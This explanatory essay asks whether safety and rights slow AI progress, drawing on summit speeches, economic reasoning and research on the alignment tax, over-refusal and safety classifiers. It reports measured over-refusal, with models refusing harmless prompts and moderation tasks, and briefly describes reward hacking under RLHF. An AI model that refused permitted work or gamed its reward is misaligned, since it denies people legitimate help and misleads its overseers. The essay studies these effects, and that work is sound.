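# Whether Safety, Rights and Competition Trade Off Against Progress in AI Development

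## The claim that AI's tradeoffs are false, and who disputes it

Policymakers disagree about whether safety rules and legal rights slow the development of artificial intelligence (AI). If they do, societies face a tradeoff, in which they can get more of one good only by accepting less of another. In a speech at the Élysée Palace in Paris on 10 February 2025, Alondra Nelson called this a "false choice", the usual phrase in AI policy for a supposed tradeoff that isn't real. Nelson is a professor at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and a former acting director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. She was speaking at President Emmanuel Macron's dinner during the AI Action Summit, to an audience of world leaders and company chiefs that included the new American vice-president, JD Vance.

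Nelson (2025), in *Three Fallacies*, named three mistakes in the way people think about AI. One is that AI exists for efficiency and scale, when its purpose should be to benefit people. Another is that public benefit will arrive by itself. The second in her order was the belief that AI forces a tradeoff within three pairs of goods: safety and progress, competition and collaboration, rights and innovation. Each of these, she said, is a false choice, and she gave four kinds of support in a sentence or two apiece:

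- Environmental standards drove the development of the catalytic converter, the device that cleans a car's exhaust.
- Aviation rules made aircraft safer and brought economies closer together.
- Open science, in which researchers share their methods and models, brought rapid advances in protein folding and climate modelling.
- Research to align AI with human values produced "sharper methods and better models".

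An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, rather than from instructions a programmer wrote line by line. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts these numbers until the model's outputs fit a mass of examples or earn a good score. Alignment is the work of making a trained model behave as people intend. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights, so that anyone can download, run and modify it.

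Nelson's examples do not cover her three pairs evenly. Converters, aircraft and alignment research bear on safety and progress, and open science bears on competition and collaboration, but none bears directly on rights and innovation. The examples also come from quite different policies (legal mandates, voluntary sharing, support for research), so success with one is weak evidence for another. Nelson describes what was gained in each case but not what was given up. For example, she says that a standard led to a new device, but not what carmakers or their customers paid for it. The claim that the tradeoffs are false depends on such accounts, though a dinner speech has no room for them.

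### The reply at the same summit

Vance spoke the next day and began by saying he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety (Vance, 2025, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*). Later in the speech he said, "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off.

He argued that light rules had let American developers experiment and invest, and that the United States would probably attract more than half of the roughly $700 billion he expected the world to spend on AI in 2028. European rules, he said, had done damage. Small firms faced endless legal costs under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, and some had blocked European users. He also said that the companies most in favor of safety rules are very often those that already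 lead the market, so governments should ask whether a proposed rule serves the public or the incumbent.

Economists can measure what the GDPR did to small firms, but the investment figure is much weaker evidence, because American capital, universities and chip designers would attract money under many different legal regimes. The point about incumbents is a reason for suspicion, but a rule that suits a large company may still be a good rule.

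Vance asked for international rules that foster AI, and near the end he allowed that safety concerns do not all "go out the window, but focus matters". That remark implies a different kind of tradeoff, over where governments direct their attention, which Nelson's examples do not cover.

The summit closed with a joint statement signed by 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission, according to the text on the Canadian Prime Minister's website. The statement's six priorities include both "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI and thriving innovation, with no suggestion that more of one might mean less of the other. The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign. This was the first time either had not signed such a statement since the summits began at Bletchley Park in England in 2023, according to the editor's note to the published text of Nelson's speech.

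The American and British refusals to sign do not clearly show that both governments accept the tradeoff. The American government gave no reasons, and the Law Gazette judged that the two countries had declined "apparently for contrary reasons". In a letter to a member of the House of Lords, the British minister Twycross (2025) wrote that her government agreed with much of the text but found too little practical clarity on global governance and too little on the harder questions of national security. That is closer to a complaint that the statement did too little for safety. But the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reported that Downing Street also spoke of "the balance between opportunity and security", which suggests a tradeoff.

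Macron, who hosted the summit, said there that "we need these rules for AI to move forward" but also favoured cutting red tape, according to DW. The mood at the summit was closer to Vance's. Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* quoted Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, as saying that the biggest risk could be missing out. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, complained that world leaders had passed up a chance to take major risks seriously.

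### Who says "false choice", and for what

Kamala Harris, then vice-president, had already used Nelson's phrase, "false choice", on 12 July 2023, at a meeting on AI with civil rights, labour and consumer leaders. A White House official had told reporters that she would reject as a false choice the idea that the country can "either advance innovation or protect consumers and rights" (Gaynor, 2023, *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of July 12, 2023*). Harris called rejecting that choice a "guiding principle" for the administration, according to The Hill's *Harris huddles with civil rights leaders on AI*. The official's briefing also pointed to the administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which Nelson had led the work on.

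Harris repeated the phrase in London on 1 November 2023, the day before she joined the Bletchley Park summit. Her speech, *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Harris, 2023), rejected the "false choice that suggests we can either protect the public or advance innovation". She treated safety broadly, covering AI-designed bioweapons but also a pensioner who loses his health plan because of a faulty algorithm and a young father in prison because of biased facial recognition. Her idea of safety included much of what Nelson would later put under rights.

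In the same speech Harris said that, without regulation, some technology companies choose profit over the wellbeing of their customers. By her account, then, companies do face a tradeoff, and the choice is false only for society as a whole. These positions are consistent, since a rule can cost a developer money and still leave the public better off. Proof that developers would lose money therefore does not refute her, but a public benefit, even if proven, gives a company no commercial reason to act alone.

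From there the phrase spread to people with opposing goals. Omidyar Network, a philanthropic investor that puts money into AI companies and funds, uses it to defend guardrails. Its chief executive, Mike Kubzansky, had also argued in spring 2024 that governments need not choose between working on AI's present harms, guarding against its long-term dangers and welcoming the technology. After a House committee approved a moratorium on state AI laws in May 2025, Omidyar Network (2025) replied that a contest between innovation and regulation "is a false choice" and asked Congress to let states regulate AI. The state proposals it praised included third-party evaluations of AI systems, whistleblower protections and systems for reporting harmful incidents.

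In late 2025, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) published *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*. It opens with the complaint that debates in Washington present "a series of false choices", including one between innovation and safety. Its nine-part plan differs a good deal from Omidyar Network's. Congress would lead in regulating how companies develop models, and the states would police harmful uses. Developers of the more powerful base models would disclose five short items, such as who built the model, when it was released and which languages it supports.

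Both organisations invest in AI, so financial interest does not explain their disagreement in any simple way. Both also concede that bad rules do harm. Omidyar Network warned that a patchwork of muddled regulations poses a risk to investors, and a16z argued that burdensome disclosure threatens startups' ability to compete. Both therefore hold that well-made rules avoid such harm, but they disagree about which rules are well made, and the phrase "false choice" does not help settle that.

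Others use the claim that the tradeoff is false to make different arguments. In *Paris Just Hosted a Major AI Summit*, Stone (2025) calls the debate between innovation and regulation a trap because it leaves governments reacting to whatever companies decide to build. He proposes public investment instead, and cites Current AI, a partnership that began at the Paris summit with $400 million for open models, datasets and auditing tools. The New York State Senate's *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn't Cut States off* argues against letting Congress override state laws. It rejects the choice between one coherent federal law and a patchwork of state laws as false, because the real alternative to the patchwork is almost no lasting federal law. It also dismisses the cost of regulation as trivial for trillion-dollar companies, which concedes that regulation does have some cost.

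People who call the tradeoff false may therefore mean at least three different things. They may mean that protecting safety or rights doesn't hold back progress, or even helps it. Nelson's remark that thoughtful governance spurs innovation comes nearest to this. They may mean that good design keeps these protections from holding back progress, as Omidyar Network and a16z do. Or they may mean that the protections do hold back progress but are worth it, in which case the tradeoff exists and they have decided which side matters more. One well-measured case of protections holding back progress would disprove the first claim but not the third.

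AI companies have recently moved away from the strongest form of this claim. *AI's Brake War* (Open Magazine, 2026) reported that in September 2026 the heads of leading frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable models of their time), including Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI, called for a slowdown to make their systems safe, and so accepted that safety slows development. Some insiders went further, telling Mills in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (2026) that the race for AI supremacy may be impossible to reconcile with safety. But some still deny the tradeoff, as shown by the title of the Center for Data Innovation's *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress* (2026), published the same September.

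### Four meanings of progress

"Progress" is as loose a word as "false choice". In these debates it means one of four things:

- **Faster gains in AI capability.** Models can do more, and sooner. This is what the developers offered to slow in September 2026, and part of what Vance meant when he promised that the United States would build the most powerful systems.
- **More new products and firms.** Vance spoke up for startups and graduate students, and a16z speaks for the young companies that it calls "Little Tech".
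- **Wider use.** Arthur Mensch, the head of the French developer Mistral, said in Paris that Europe and the world need to adopt the technology faster. Omidyar Network's statement of July 2025 on the White House's AI plan rests on this sense too: rules for cars and medicines, it argues, sped up adoption because they built public trust.
- **Greater benefit to people.** For Nelson this is the purpose of AI, and she treats growth and productivity as mere functions of it.

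A law can advance one kind of progress while slowing another. If a law requires independent tests before a company releases a model, the release comes later, and a small firm may drop out because it cannot afford the tests. But hospitals that would not have bought an untested model may buy a tested one. Capability gains slow and fewer new firms compete, while use grows. The effect on benefit depends on what the tests catch and how much good the model would have done during the delay. Nelson and Vance could both be right about such a law.

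Nelson's sense of "progress" also makes her claim easier to defend. If progress means benefit to people, a system that injures them is not progress, and safety can hardly conflict with progress. The claim is still not true by definition, because people also lose benefits when a useful medical tool arrives a year late. But evidence that a rule reduced the number of startups would not count directly against her claim, and evidence of public benefit would not rebut a critic who worries about losing the lead to China.

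Anyone judging such a claim therefore has to settle several questions, and the order matters. Nobody can answer a question about model capability with a study of startups, or weigh a loss before knowing roughly how big it is.

1. Which two goods does the claim concern? "Progress" needs one of its four senses, and "safety" needs to be equally definite, since a test for bioweapons risk and a ban on biased hiring tools may have quite different costs.
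2. Who would bear the cost: a frontier developer, a startup or the public?
3. What is the alternative? A particular rule or practice has to stand against what would really happen without it.
4. Is there a cost, and how large is it? The evidence has to separate the effect of the rule from everything else that changed at the same time.
5. Could a better design have achieved the same protection for less?
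6. If some cost remains, is the protection worth it?

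## How to state a tradeoff so that evidence can test it

Economists describe tradeoffs with a possibility frontier, the set of best available combinations of two goods. On the frontier, gaining more of one good means losing some of the other, but below it, people can gain more of one without losing any of the other. Two people may therefore disagree about whether a tradeoff exists only because they assume different starting points.

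Suppose a developer releases 10 models a year and has an incident rate of 2%, which is the share of customers who suffer a serious failure. A manager notices that two teams run the same tests while nobody checks for a common fault. She moves one team to that fault, and the rate falls to 1%. Safety improves without reducing the number of releases because the developer had been wasting effort.

Once the waste is gone, further safety gains mean fewer releases. To reach 0.5%, the engineers must test each model for longer, so they finish only 7 releases a year. This is a real tradeoff, because the developer has no available way to achieve both 10 releases and a rate of 0.5%.

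Later, someone invents an automated tester that finds faults overnight. The developer can now have 10 releases at 0.5%, or 14 at 1%. The frontier has shifted outward, but the developer still has to choose between those two options.

Suppose it chooses the lower rate. The developer then gives up four extra releases a year in exchange for fewer incidents. An outsider who compared the first year with the last might miss this tradeoff, because they would see the same 10 releases and a quarter of the incidents. Similarly, in Nelson's catalytic converter example, cleaner cars and a growing car industry do not show that the standard had no downside, since carmakers might have done better still without it. If the standard prompted the invention, though, it helped to shift the frontier, and an early loss may have led to a later gain.

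### What a claim has to specify

"Longer testing slows progress" sounds like a clear claim about that developer, but nobody can check it without four more details.

- The sense of progress. Releases fell from 10 to 7, but more people may use each one. Official statistics can blur this difference. Under the OECD's *Oslo Manual 2018* (2018), the standard guide to measuring innovation, a product that is new to one firm can count as an innovation even if other firms already use it.
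- Who pays. The developer loses three releases. Its rivals may pick up the customers, in which case the public loses much less than the developer does.
- The period. Testing costs money at once, while the value of a new product becomes clear only some time after people start to use it. A one-year study will therefore catch most of the cost and little of the benefit.
- The comparison. Seven releases is a loss against 10. It is a gain if, without the extra tests, an accident would have led regulators to halt releases for half the year and left the developer with 5.

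These details turn a slogan into a prediction that could prove wrong, such as "In the three years after this law takes effect, the small developers it covers will launch as many products as they would have without it."

The evidence needed to refute a "false choice" claim also depends on which of its three meanings the speaker intends. One well-measured loss refutes the claim that protection causes no loss, but a small study that finds no loss supports that claim only weakly. If researchers could detect only a drop of 20% or more, they would miss a real loss of 10%.

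If the claim is that good design avoids the tradeoff, a loss under one law doesn't refute it, because a better law might have prevented the loss. The evidence would have to show that even the best designs known cause some loss. A defender can always appeal to a design that nobody has tried, so the claim becomes testable only when the defender specifies a design.

If the speaker means that the gain is worth the loss, a critic has to show that the loss outweighs the gain. With 1,000 customers, the hypothetical developer's longer tests spare five of them a serious failure but result in three fewer releases. Two people could accept both numbers and still disagree, because they value the failures and the releases differently.

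### Separating a rule's effect from everything else

Each of these tests needs an estimate of what would have happened without the rule, which nobody can observe. Researchers often approximate it with difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in a group affected by a rule with the change in a similar group outside it. Suppose that one of two regions passes an AI law, and that researchers count new AI products in both (the figures are invented):

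| | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region with the law | 40 | 46 | +6 |
| Region without it | 60 | 72 | +12 |

Difference-in-differences subtracts the change in the region without the law from the change in the region with it: 6 − 12 = −6. The estimate is that the law reduced output by six products, even though output rose in the region with the law. Looking at that region alone would suggest that the law added six products. Comparing the two regions only after the law would suggest that it reduced output by 26, but 20 of that gap existed beforehand.

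That estimate assumes that, without the law, both regions would have added the same number of products. If both would instead have grown by the same percentage, the region with the law would have reached 48 products, so the law reduced its total by only two. Researchers look at earlier years to see which pattern the regions followed.

The method also fails if the law affects the comparison group. Suppose the law's only effect was to make firms launch three products across the border instead. Without the law, the regions would have reached 49 and 69, a rise of nine each. With it, the count rose by six in the region with the law and by twelve in the other. The method therefore gives a loss of six, although the region with the law lost three products and the world lost none.

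Directly comparing the United States with Europe is a much weaker test. Mathias Risse's *A Commentary on Why Global AI Governance is Failing Human Rights* describes the United States as home to most frontier AI laboratories, the dominant cloud companies and the largest pools of venture capital. Any of these could help explain the technology gap between the two economies, and a European law cannot have caused the part of the gap that existed before it. The OECD also cautions that some indicators that work within one country do not work across countries, because language, culture and context differ.

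The United States has rules too. Risse lists federal laws on health, credit and children's data, and privacy laws in California, Colorado, Connecticut and Virginia. Companies outside Europe also adapt their products to European law to keep European customers, a pattern known as the Brussels effect. If European rules slow firms on both sides of the Atlantic, comparing the two regions will understate the slowdown.

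A comparison of firms within Europe would be more promising. The EU's AI Act lets firms with fewer than 10 employees and under €2 million in turnover use a simplified quality management system for high-risk AI. Researchers could follow firms just above and just below those limits, before and after the quality management requirement takes effect. They would have to check whether firms stay small on purpose to keep using the simplified system.

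### Arguments that a tradeoff must exist

Some people who work on AI safety think the tradeoff follows from logic, whatever such studies find. They argue that for almost any goal, and almost any agent that achieves it safely, some other agent could achieve even more of it unsafely. (An agent here is any system that acts to reach a goal.) An agent that ignores safety can choose every plan open to a safe agent and others besides, so its best result cannot be worse. If A is the set of all plans, S the safe plans within it, and f the amount of the goal that a plan achieves, then

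max f over S ≤ max f over A.

For example, an agent told to cut a building's electricity bill might save 20% by safe means, and 23% if it could also switch off the smoke extractors.

The inequality is correct, but the two sides can be equal. When the best plan is safe, requiring safety doesn't reduce performance, and this may be common among weaker systems that can do little harm. The inequality also doesn't give the size of the gap, which could be 3 percentage points or 50, so engineers have to measure how much performance a real model loses (its "alignment tax"). And it compares the best possible agents. Real developers, like the one whose two teams ran the same tests, may be far from the best, so proving that a frontier exists doesn't show that anyone has reached it.

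The choice of goal matters too. If the goal is to cut the bill without endangering anyone, switching off the extractors does less to achieve it.

Other writers add a third good and speak of a "trilemma", which suggests that a society can have any two of the three but not all. Siddarth, Huang and Wang launched the Collective Intelligence Project, an incubator for new ways of governing technology, with a white paper on one such trilemma. Its three goods are progress (here, advancing technological capability), safety and public participation. The paper describes three ways to fail:

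- "Capitalist acceleration" gives up safety for progress and leaves the public to participate as consumers and investors.
- "Authoritarian technocracy" gives up participation for safety by trusting a few companies or states with dangerous technology.
- "Shared stagnation" gives up progress for participation.

The Collective Intelligence Project calls its framework a trilemma, but it looks for a fourth path that achieves all three goods, and it criticizes rival camps for assuming that the goods exclude one another. It wants people to decide any remaining tradeoffs by looking at outcomes. The three failures it describes each keep a "basic" amount of the third good, so they are matters of degree.

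Yoshua Bengio and Daniel Privitera, who runs a centre on AI risks, replied to this trilemma in TIME before the Bletchley Park summit. "In reality, we do not have to choose," they wrote, and offered four compatible policies: investment in beneficial uses of AI, research on trustworthy AI, democratic oversight, and monitoring of advanced development. If the package works, it shows that governments are inside the frontier today and can gain on all three goods at once, though they could still reach the frontier later. Bengio and Privitera also suggest that only certified laboratories might train the next generation of models, and allow that the world may need to slow or pause some development. Both measures would give up some progress or participation for safety.

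Sebastian Elbaum and Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations published "The AI Trilemma" in *Foreign Affairs* in February 2026. In the Council's podcast episode *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the “Singularity Delusion”*, Mallaby later summed up the argument by saying that American policymakers want to stay ahead of China, calm an anxious public and keep innovation alive, and that these goals conflict "in certain respects". How much they conflict depends on what "ahead" means. Mallaby thinks the race may depend less on who builds the smartest model first than on which country puts AI to work across its economy. If so, the compulsory pre-release tests he favours would do little to weaken America's position, even if they delayed the best model by a month. The same delay could do serious harm to that position if being first decides everything.

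In Risse's trilemma, a government whose AI rules are to protect human rights needs the reach to enforce them, technological power, and a commitment to rights. He finds that China has reach and power without the commitment, that the United States has power without adequate governance, and that the EU has the commitment without the power. These three cases cannot show that meeting one condition prevents a government from meeting another. For example, the EU's commitment to rights may have weakened its technology industry, or the industry may have been weak for other reasons.

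Risse says that each bloc has "at most two" of the conditions and that the United States has serious deficits in its commitment to rights. This also leaves room for doubt about the tradeoff, because a country that lacks both governance and commitment to rights has not traded one for the other and could probably improve on both. Risse calls the trilemma a political condition that can change, though he thinks it is real for countries outside the three blocs, which must position themselves among flawed models.

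Social Europe's *Democracy, Control, or Competitiveness* (2026) has another set of three goods. An author who can choose the goods can probably find three that no country combines, so the lack of such a country is by itself poor evidence that the goods conflict.

### When a definition decides the question

Trilemmas at least leave room for evidence, whereas a definition can settle the question before anyone gathers any. In *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights, Is It Innovation*, Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025) set out to debunk the idea that regulation impedes innovation. They treat innovation as "inherently synonymous with responsible innovation". By their definition, a system that systematically violates rights is not innovation, because it is not responsible, so a rule that blocks such a system does not impede innovation.

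This reasoning is valid, but it uses no facts about any company. Suppose a rule blocks two products that violate rights and eight harmless ones whose makers cannot afford the paperwork. Under the definition, only the eight harmless products count as losses. Only evidence can show how many products of each kind a real rule blocks.

The philosopher Charles Stevenson named this move "persuasive definition" in 1938. ICAR's *Persuasive Definition* reproduces his explanation that the speaker changes what a familiar word describes but keeps its emotional force, and so redirects people's attitudes. "Innovation" is a word of praise, and the new definition reserves it for systems that respect rights. *Is Every Definition Persuasive?* (Pruś and Aberdein, 2022) recounts the dispute that followed. Richard Robinson called persuasive definition "at best a mistake and at worst a lie", because listeners change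 their values while believing they have only corrected their facts. Douglas Walton replied that it can be a legitimate argument, which needs reasons like any other.

Walton's view is fairer to Eguiluz and colleagues, who state their definition openly and give moral reasons for it. One of their cases is SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud that a court ruled in 2020 had violated human rights. People may reasonably refuse to praise such a system. That supports the view that protecting rights is worth some loss of progress, but it gives no reason to think that no progress is lost.

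The OECD defines an innovation as a new or improved product or process that differs significantly from what an organisation had before, and that the organisation has put to use or offered to users. The definition doesn't require any benefit, so SyRI could count as a bad innovation. Opponents of regulation can also misuse definitions. If they define innovation as what firms build without asking permission, every licensing rule reduces innovation by definition, whatever its results.

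Eguiluz and colleagues also make claims that evidence could refute. They expect the AI Act to increase trust and legal certainty, and they cite the Porter hypothesis, which holds that well-designed regulation can spur innovation, sometimes by enough to repay the cost of complying. They credit the GDPR with catalysing differential privacy, which adds random noise to results so that they reveal little about any one person, and federated learning, which trains a model without collecting users' data in one place. Researchers had invented both before the GDPR took effect in 2018, so the claim to test is that the law sped up their development or use. A study could compare how quickly firms subject to the GDPR and firms not subject to it adopted these techniques before and after 2018. The result would be the same under either definition of innovation.

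## What safety work costs a model, and what it adds

Nobody can watch the same country with and without a law, but engineers can do almost exactly that with a model. They keep a copy, apply a safety step to the other copy, and give both the same tests. The performance, money or time lost is the alignment tax. For reasoning ability, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, write it as

tax = max(0, score before − score after).

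If safety training takes a model from 80% to 74% on a set of maths problems, the tax is 6 points. If the score rises to 83% instead, the tax is zero, because the formula leaves out gains. Anyone testing Nelson's claim that alignment research improves models therefore has to record gains separately.

Safety work can affect more than a model's accuracy. It uses computing power, once in training and sometimes again on every request. It can increase latency, the time a user waits for an answer. It can also make a model refuse harmless requests, which engineers call over-refusal. A method that does well on one of these measures may do badly on another.

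### Training with human feedback

The best-known alignment method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards the kind of answer people prefer. GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, had learned only to continue text, so it might answer a question with more questions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, turned it into InstructGPT, which follows instructions. They worked in three steps:

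1. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 prompts.
2. Contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, for 33,000 prompts. The team used the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer a score r. It predicts that people will prefer answer A to answer B with probability 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), so a lead of 2 points means 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the contractors' choices.
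3. The model from the first step answered new prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm adjusted the weights to raise the scores. A penalty kept the model close to where it had started, since a model that pursues the score too hard can find answers that score well without being good.

The contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, the contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time, or 71% if GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. On tasks where every fact had to come from a supplied text, answers from InstructGPT models contained made-up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

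The training also lowered scores on public tests of reading comprehension, sentence completion and French-to-English translation. The team then mixed some of GPT-3's original training text into the third step. This made the drops smaller on every test and raised one sentence-completion score above GPT-3's, but scores on translation and two reading tests stayed below GPT-3's. The extra training took 60 petaflop/s-days of compute for the largest model, about 1.6% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3.

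InstructGPT is better evidence about usefulness than about safety. During training, the team prioritized helpfulness over harmlessness, and in most cases the model followed instructions even when doing so could cause harm. When a prompt asked for toxic text, its output was more toxic than GPT-3's.

Anthropic researchers reported in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) that modest alignment measures did not hurt large models. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), they used RLHF to train models of many sizes to be both helpful and harmless. Small models lost capability, a loss the paper describes as a "severe" alignment tax. Models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved on general language tests when the prompt contained no worked examples,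 and did about as well as before when it did. The paper calls these gains "alignment bonuses" and warns that work on small models alone could mislead people about large ones.

Helpfulness and harmlessness did conflict. A reward model trained only on judgments of helpfulness did much worse than chance at picking the less harmful answer, and the reverse was also true. Reward models trained on both kinds of judgment handled the conflict, and larger ones handled it better, so size eased the tradeoff, at least for the chatbots of 2022.

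### The tax on reasoning models

Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, reopened the question. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe responses. They tried two datasets. DirectRefusal responses contain a short fixed thought and a flat refusal, while SafeChain responses contain long reasoning before the refusal. They then tested the model's accuracy on three sets of hard maths and science questions, and its harmfulness on 1,000 dangerous prompts.

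| Model | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then trained on DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Then trained on SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal made the model very safe but left it worse at reasoning than before its reasoning training. SafeChain lowered reasoning scores by 7 points and roughly halved the harmful answers. The 7-point figure is partly noisy because one of the three tests has only 30 problems, so a single problem moves that test's score by 3.3 points.

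Results on a second model, LIMO32B, look more like waste than a tradeoff. SafeChain training lowered its science score from 49.5% to 41.4% and raised its share of harmful answers from 29.5% to 30.5%. The model would have been more accurate and slightly safer without that training, so the trained version was well inside the possibility frontier.

Huang and colleagues concluded that the tradeoff seemed unavoidable in their set-up, which was simple. They trained for reasoning first and safety second, by imitation alone, in 10 to 15 minutes on eight chips. DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model they used as a template, describes a final stage of reinforcement learning for both safety and reasoning. Later researchers therefore asked why learning to refuse would damage a model's maths, and their answers led to different remedies.

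One possible explanation for the loss of reasoning ability was that safety training changes far too much of the model. Ordinary fine-tuning can alter every weight, although earlier research suggests that refusal depends on only a few directions among them. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, froze the original weights and added a small correction to each of many weight tables. For a table of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, the smallest such correction has 2,000 adjustable numbers instead of a million. With the same DirectRefusal data, models of 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters became about as safe as under full training and kept most of their reasoning ability. Some lost a little on coding or maths, and the 7-billion model improved. Much of the tax that Huang and colleagues measured with DirectRefusal therefore came from the training method.

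Xue and Mirzasoleiman did not test their method against people trying to get around refusals. The method also failed on models without reasoning training, as their theory had predicted.

The style of the safety examples may also contribute to the loss in reasoning. Researchers usually copy the examples from a different model, so training on them also pulls the target model away from its own style of reasoning. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) had the target model reword the examples before training. (Huang had also led the *Safety Tax* study.) A 7-billion-parameter model's reasoning score fell from 57.8% to 18.5% with the original DirectRefusal examples, but only to 48.7% with the reworded ones. Its average safety score was slightly lower with the reworded examples, at 96.3% instead of 99.5%. On two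 other datasets, reasoning scores were 3 and 21 points higher with rewording than without it, but still about 14 to 16 points lower than before safety training.

Sun and colleagues went after the conflict itself. At each training step they calculate which change to the weights would most improve safety and which would most improve reasoning. If g is the safety change and h the reasoning change, and the two point in opposing directions, they replace g with

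g − (g·h / h·h) h,

which removes the part of the safety change that would damage reasoning. A 7-billion-parameter model's average safety score rose from 44.0 to 92.8, while its average on maths, coding and general knowledge slipped from 65.5 to 64.8. A 14-billion-parameter model went from 73.4 to 73.8 on the same general tests. The team also trained DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, which lost 1.3 points on a knowledge test.

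Developers may also be able to prevent some of the damage that safety training has to repair. In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, the model gave harmful answers to 16.7% of dangerous prompts before reasoning training and 60.4% afterwards. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) reports that a different training method, which rewards answers that can be checked automatically, improved reasoning without making models less safe.

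*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as a loss that safety training will "inevitably" cause. "Inevitably" is too strong, since Bai and colleagues found bonuses and some later runs showed gains. But the survey also notes that a slight loss usually remained after applying the remedies known by then, and the 2026 results mostly fit this pattern. This evidence suggests that good design removes most of the tax on reasoning accuracy, and sometimes all of it.

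### Wrongly refused requests

Safety training can leave a model's reasoning score level while making the model refuse many more harmless requests. Sun and colleagues also gave their 7-billion-parameter model harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as a question about killing a computer process. Its refusal rate rose from 4.7% before safety training to 47.7% after. When the team added harmless examples to the training, the rate fell to 22.3%, but the average score on two safety tests also fell, from 99.0 to 96.1.

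The paper's safety scores indicate that the version with nearly intact reasoning refused 47.7% of these harmless prompts, although its tax is only 0.7 points by the formula at the start of this section. The refusal rate in daily use would be far lower, because such prompts are much rarer in ordinary traffic than in a test designed to provoke mistakes. These refusals are still a real drawback, which a maths test does not measure.

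Wrong refusals vary widely among commercial models too. *BioFirewall* (2026) asked three Claude models to judge whether biological sequences were hazardous. Claude Sonnet 5 declined to engage with 37.6% of the harmless ones, Opus 4.8 with 6.6%, and Haiku 4.5 with none. Haiku didn't decline any toxin sequences either, so its record shows a lack of caution rather than good judgment. Sonnet declined 82.8% of toxin sequences and Opus 76.4%, a gap small enough to be chance. Sonnet's extra refusals of harmless sequences therefore came with little or no extra caution about toxins, which suggests it could make fewer wrong refusals without becoming less cautious.

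Over-refusal can interfere with safety work. *GMP* (2026), a test of how well models moderate online content, excluded some models from its main results because they refused to process the material. The open-weight GPT-oss 20B failed to respond to more than 90% of the items, often returning an empty output.

### What filters add to each request

Developers also add filters, or classifiers, to a finished model. These are usually smaller models that check requests, answers or both, and block any they classify as dangerous. Filters don't change the main model's abilities, so their drawbacks are extra computing, slower responses and refusals of harmless requests.

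Anthropic reported that its first such system raised computing costs by 23.7% and refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points. These increases "limited the deployment viability" of the system, according to the company's follow-up paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026). Both figures are averages, and a working chemist would have had far more questions wrongly refused than the average user. In tests for *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the filters wrongly blocked 1.5% of fairly easy chemistry questions and 26% of graduate-level ones. Larger filters made fewer such mistakes, so a developer could reduce wrong refusals by using more computing.

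The newer system avoids much of this with a cascade. A filter that needs little computing checks every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a filter that needs more. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on processor design that collects published overheads, puts the new overhead at roughly 1% of computing on traffic to Claude Opus 4.0. Over a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system refused 0.05% of harmless queries. *Exstill* also points out that if the first filter misses a harmful exchange, the second never checks it.

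Filters that run before an answer appears make people wait. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) reports that a safety check on each action by an AI agent took a median of 67.6 milliseconds on a laptop, which would add about 13.5 seconds over 200 actions. Nearly all of that time went on starting the checking program. The check itself took about a millisecond at most, so better engineering could probably remove much of the delay. OpenAI sometimes avoids the wait by running its slower safety check alongside the answer, according to *Exstill*, though a check that finishes late may find a problem after the user has seen the answer.

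Not all developers publish figures on the cost of safety work. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it added monitoring to all external use in which the model operates tools and said only that the computing cost was "significant".

If a model costs $2,000 to run for a million requests, a filter that adds 23.7% to that cost adds $474, and one that adds 1% adds $20. The $2,000 figure is plausible, since *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) measured $463 to $2,702 per million requests for large models on one classification task. Small specialized models cost $7 to $11 on the same task.

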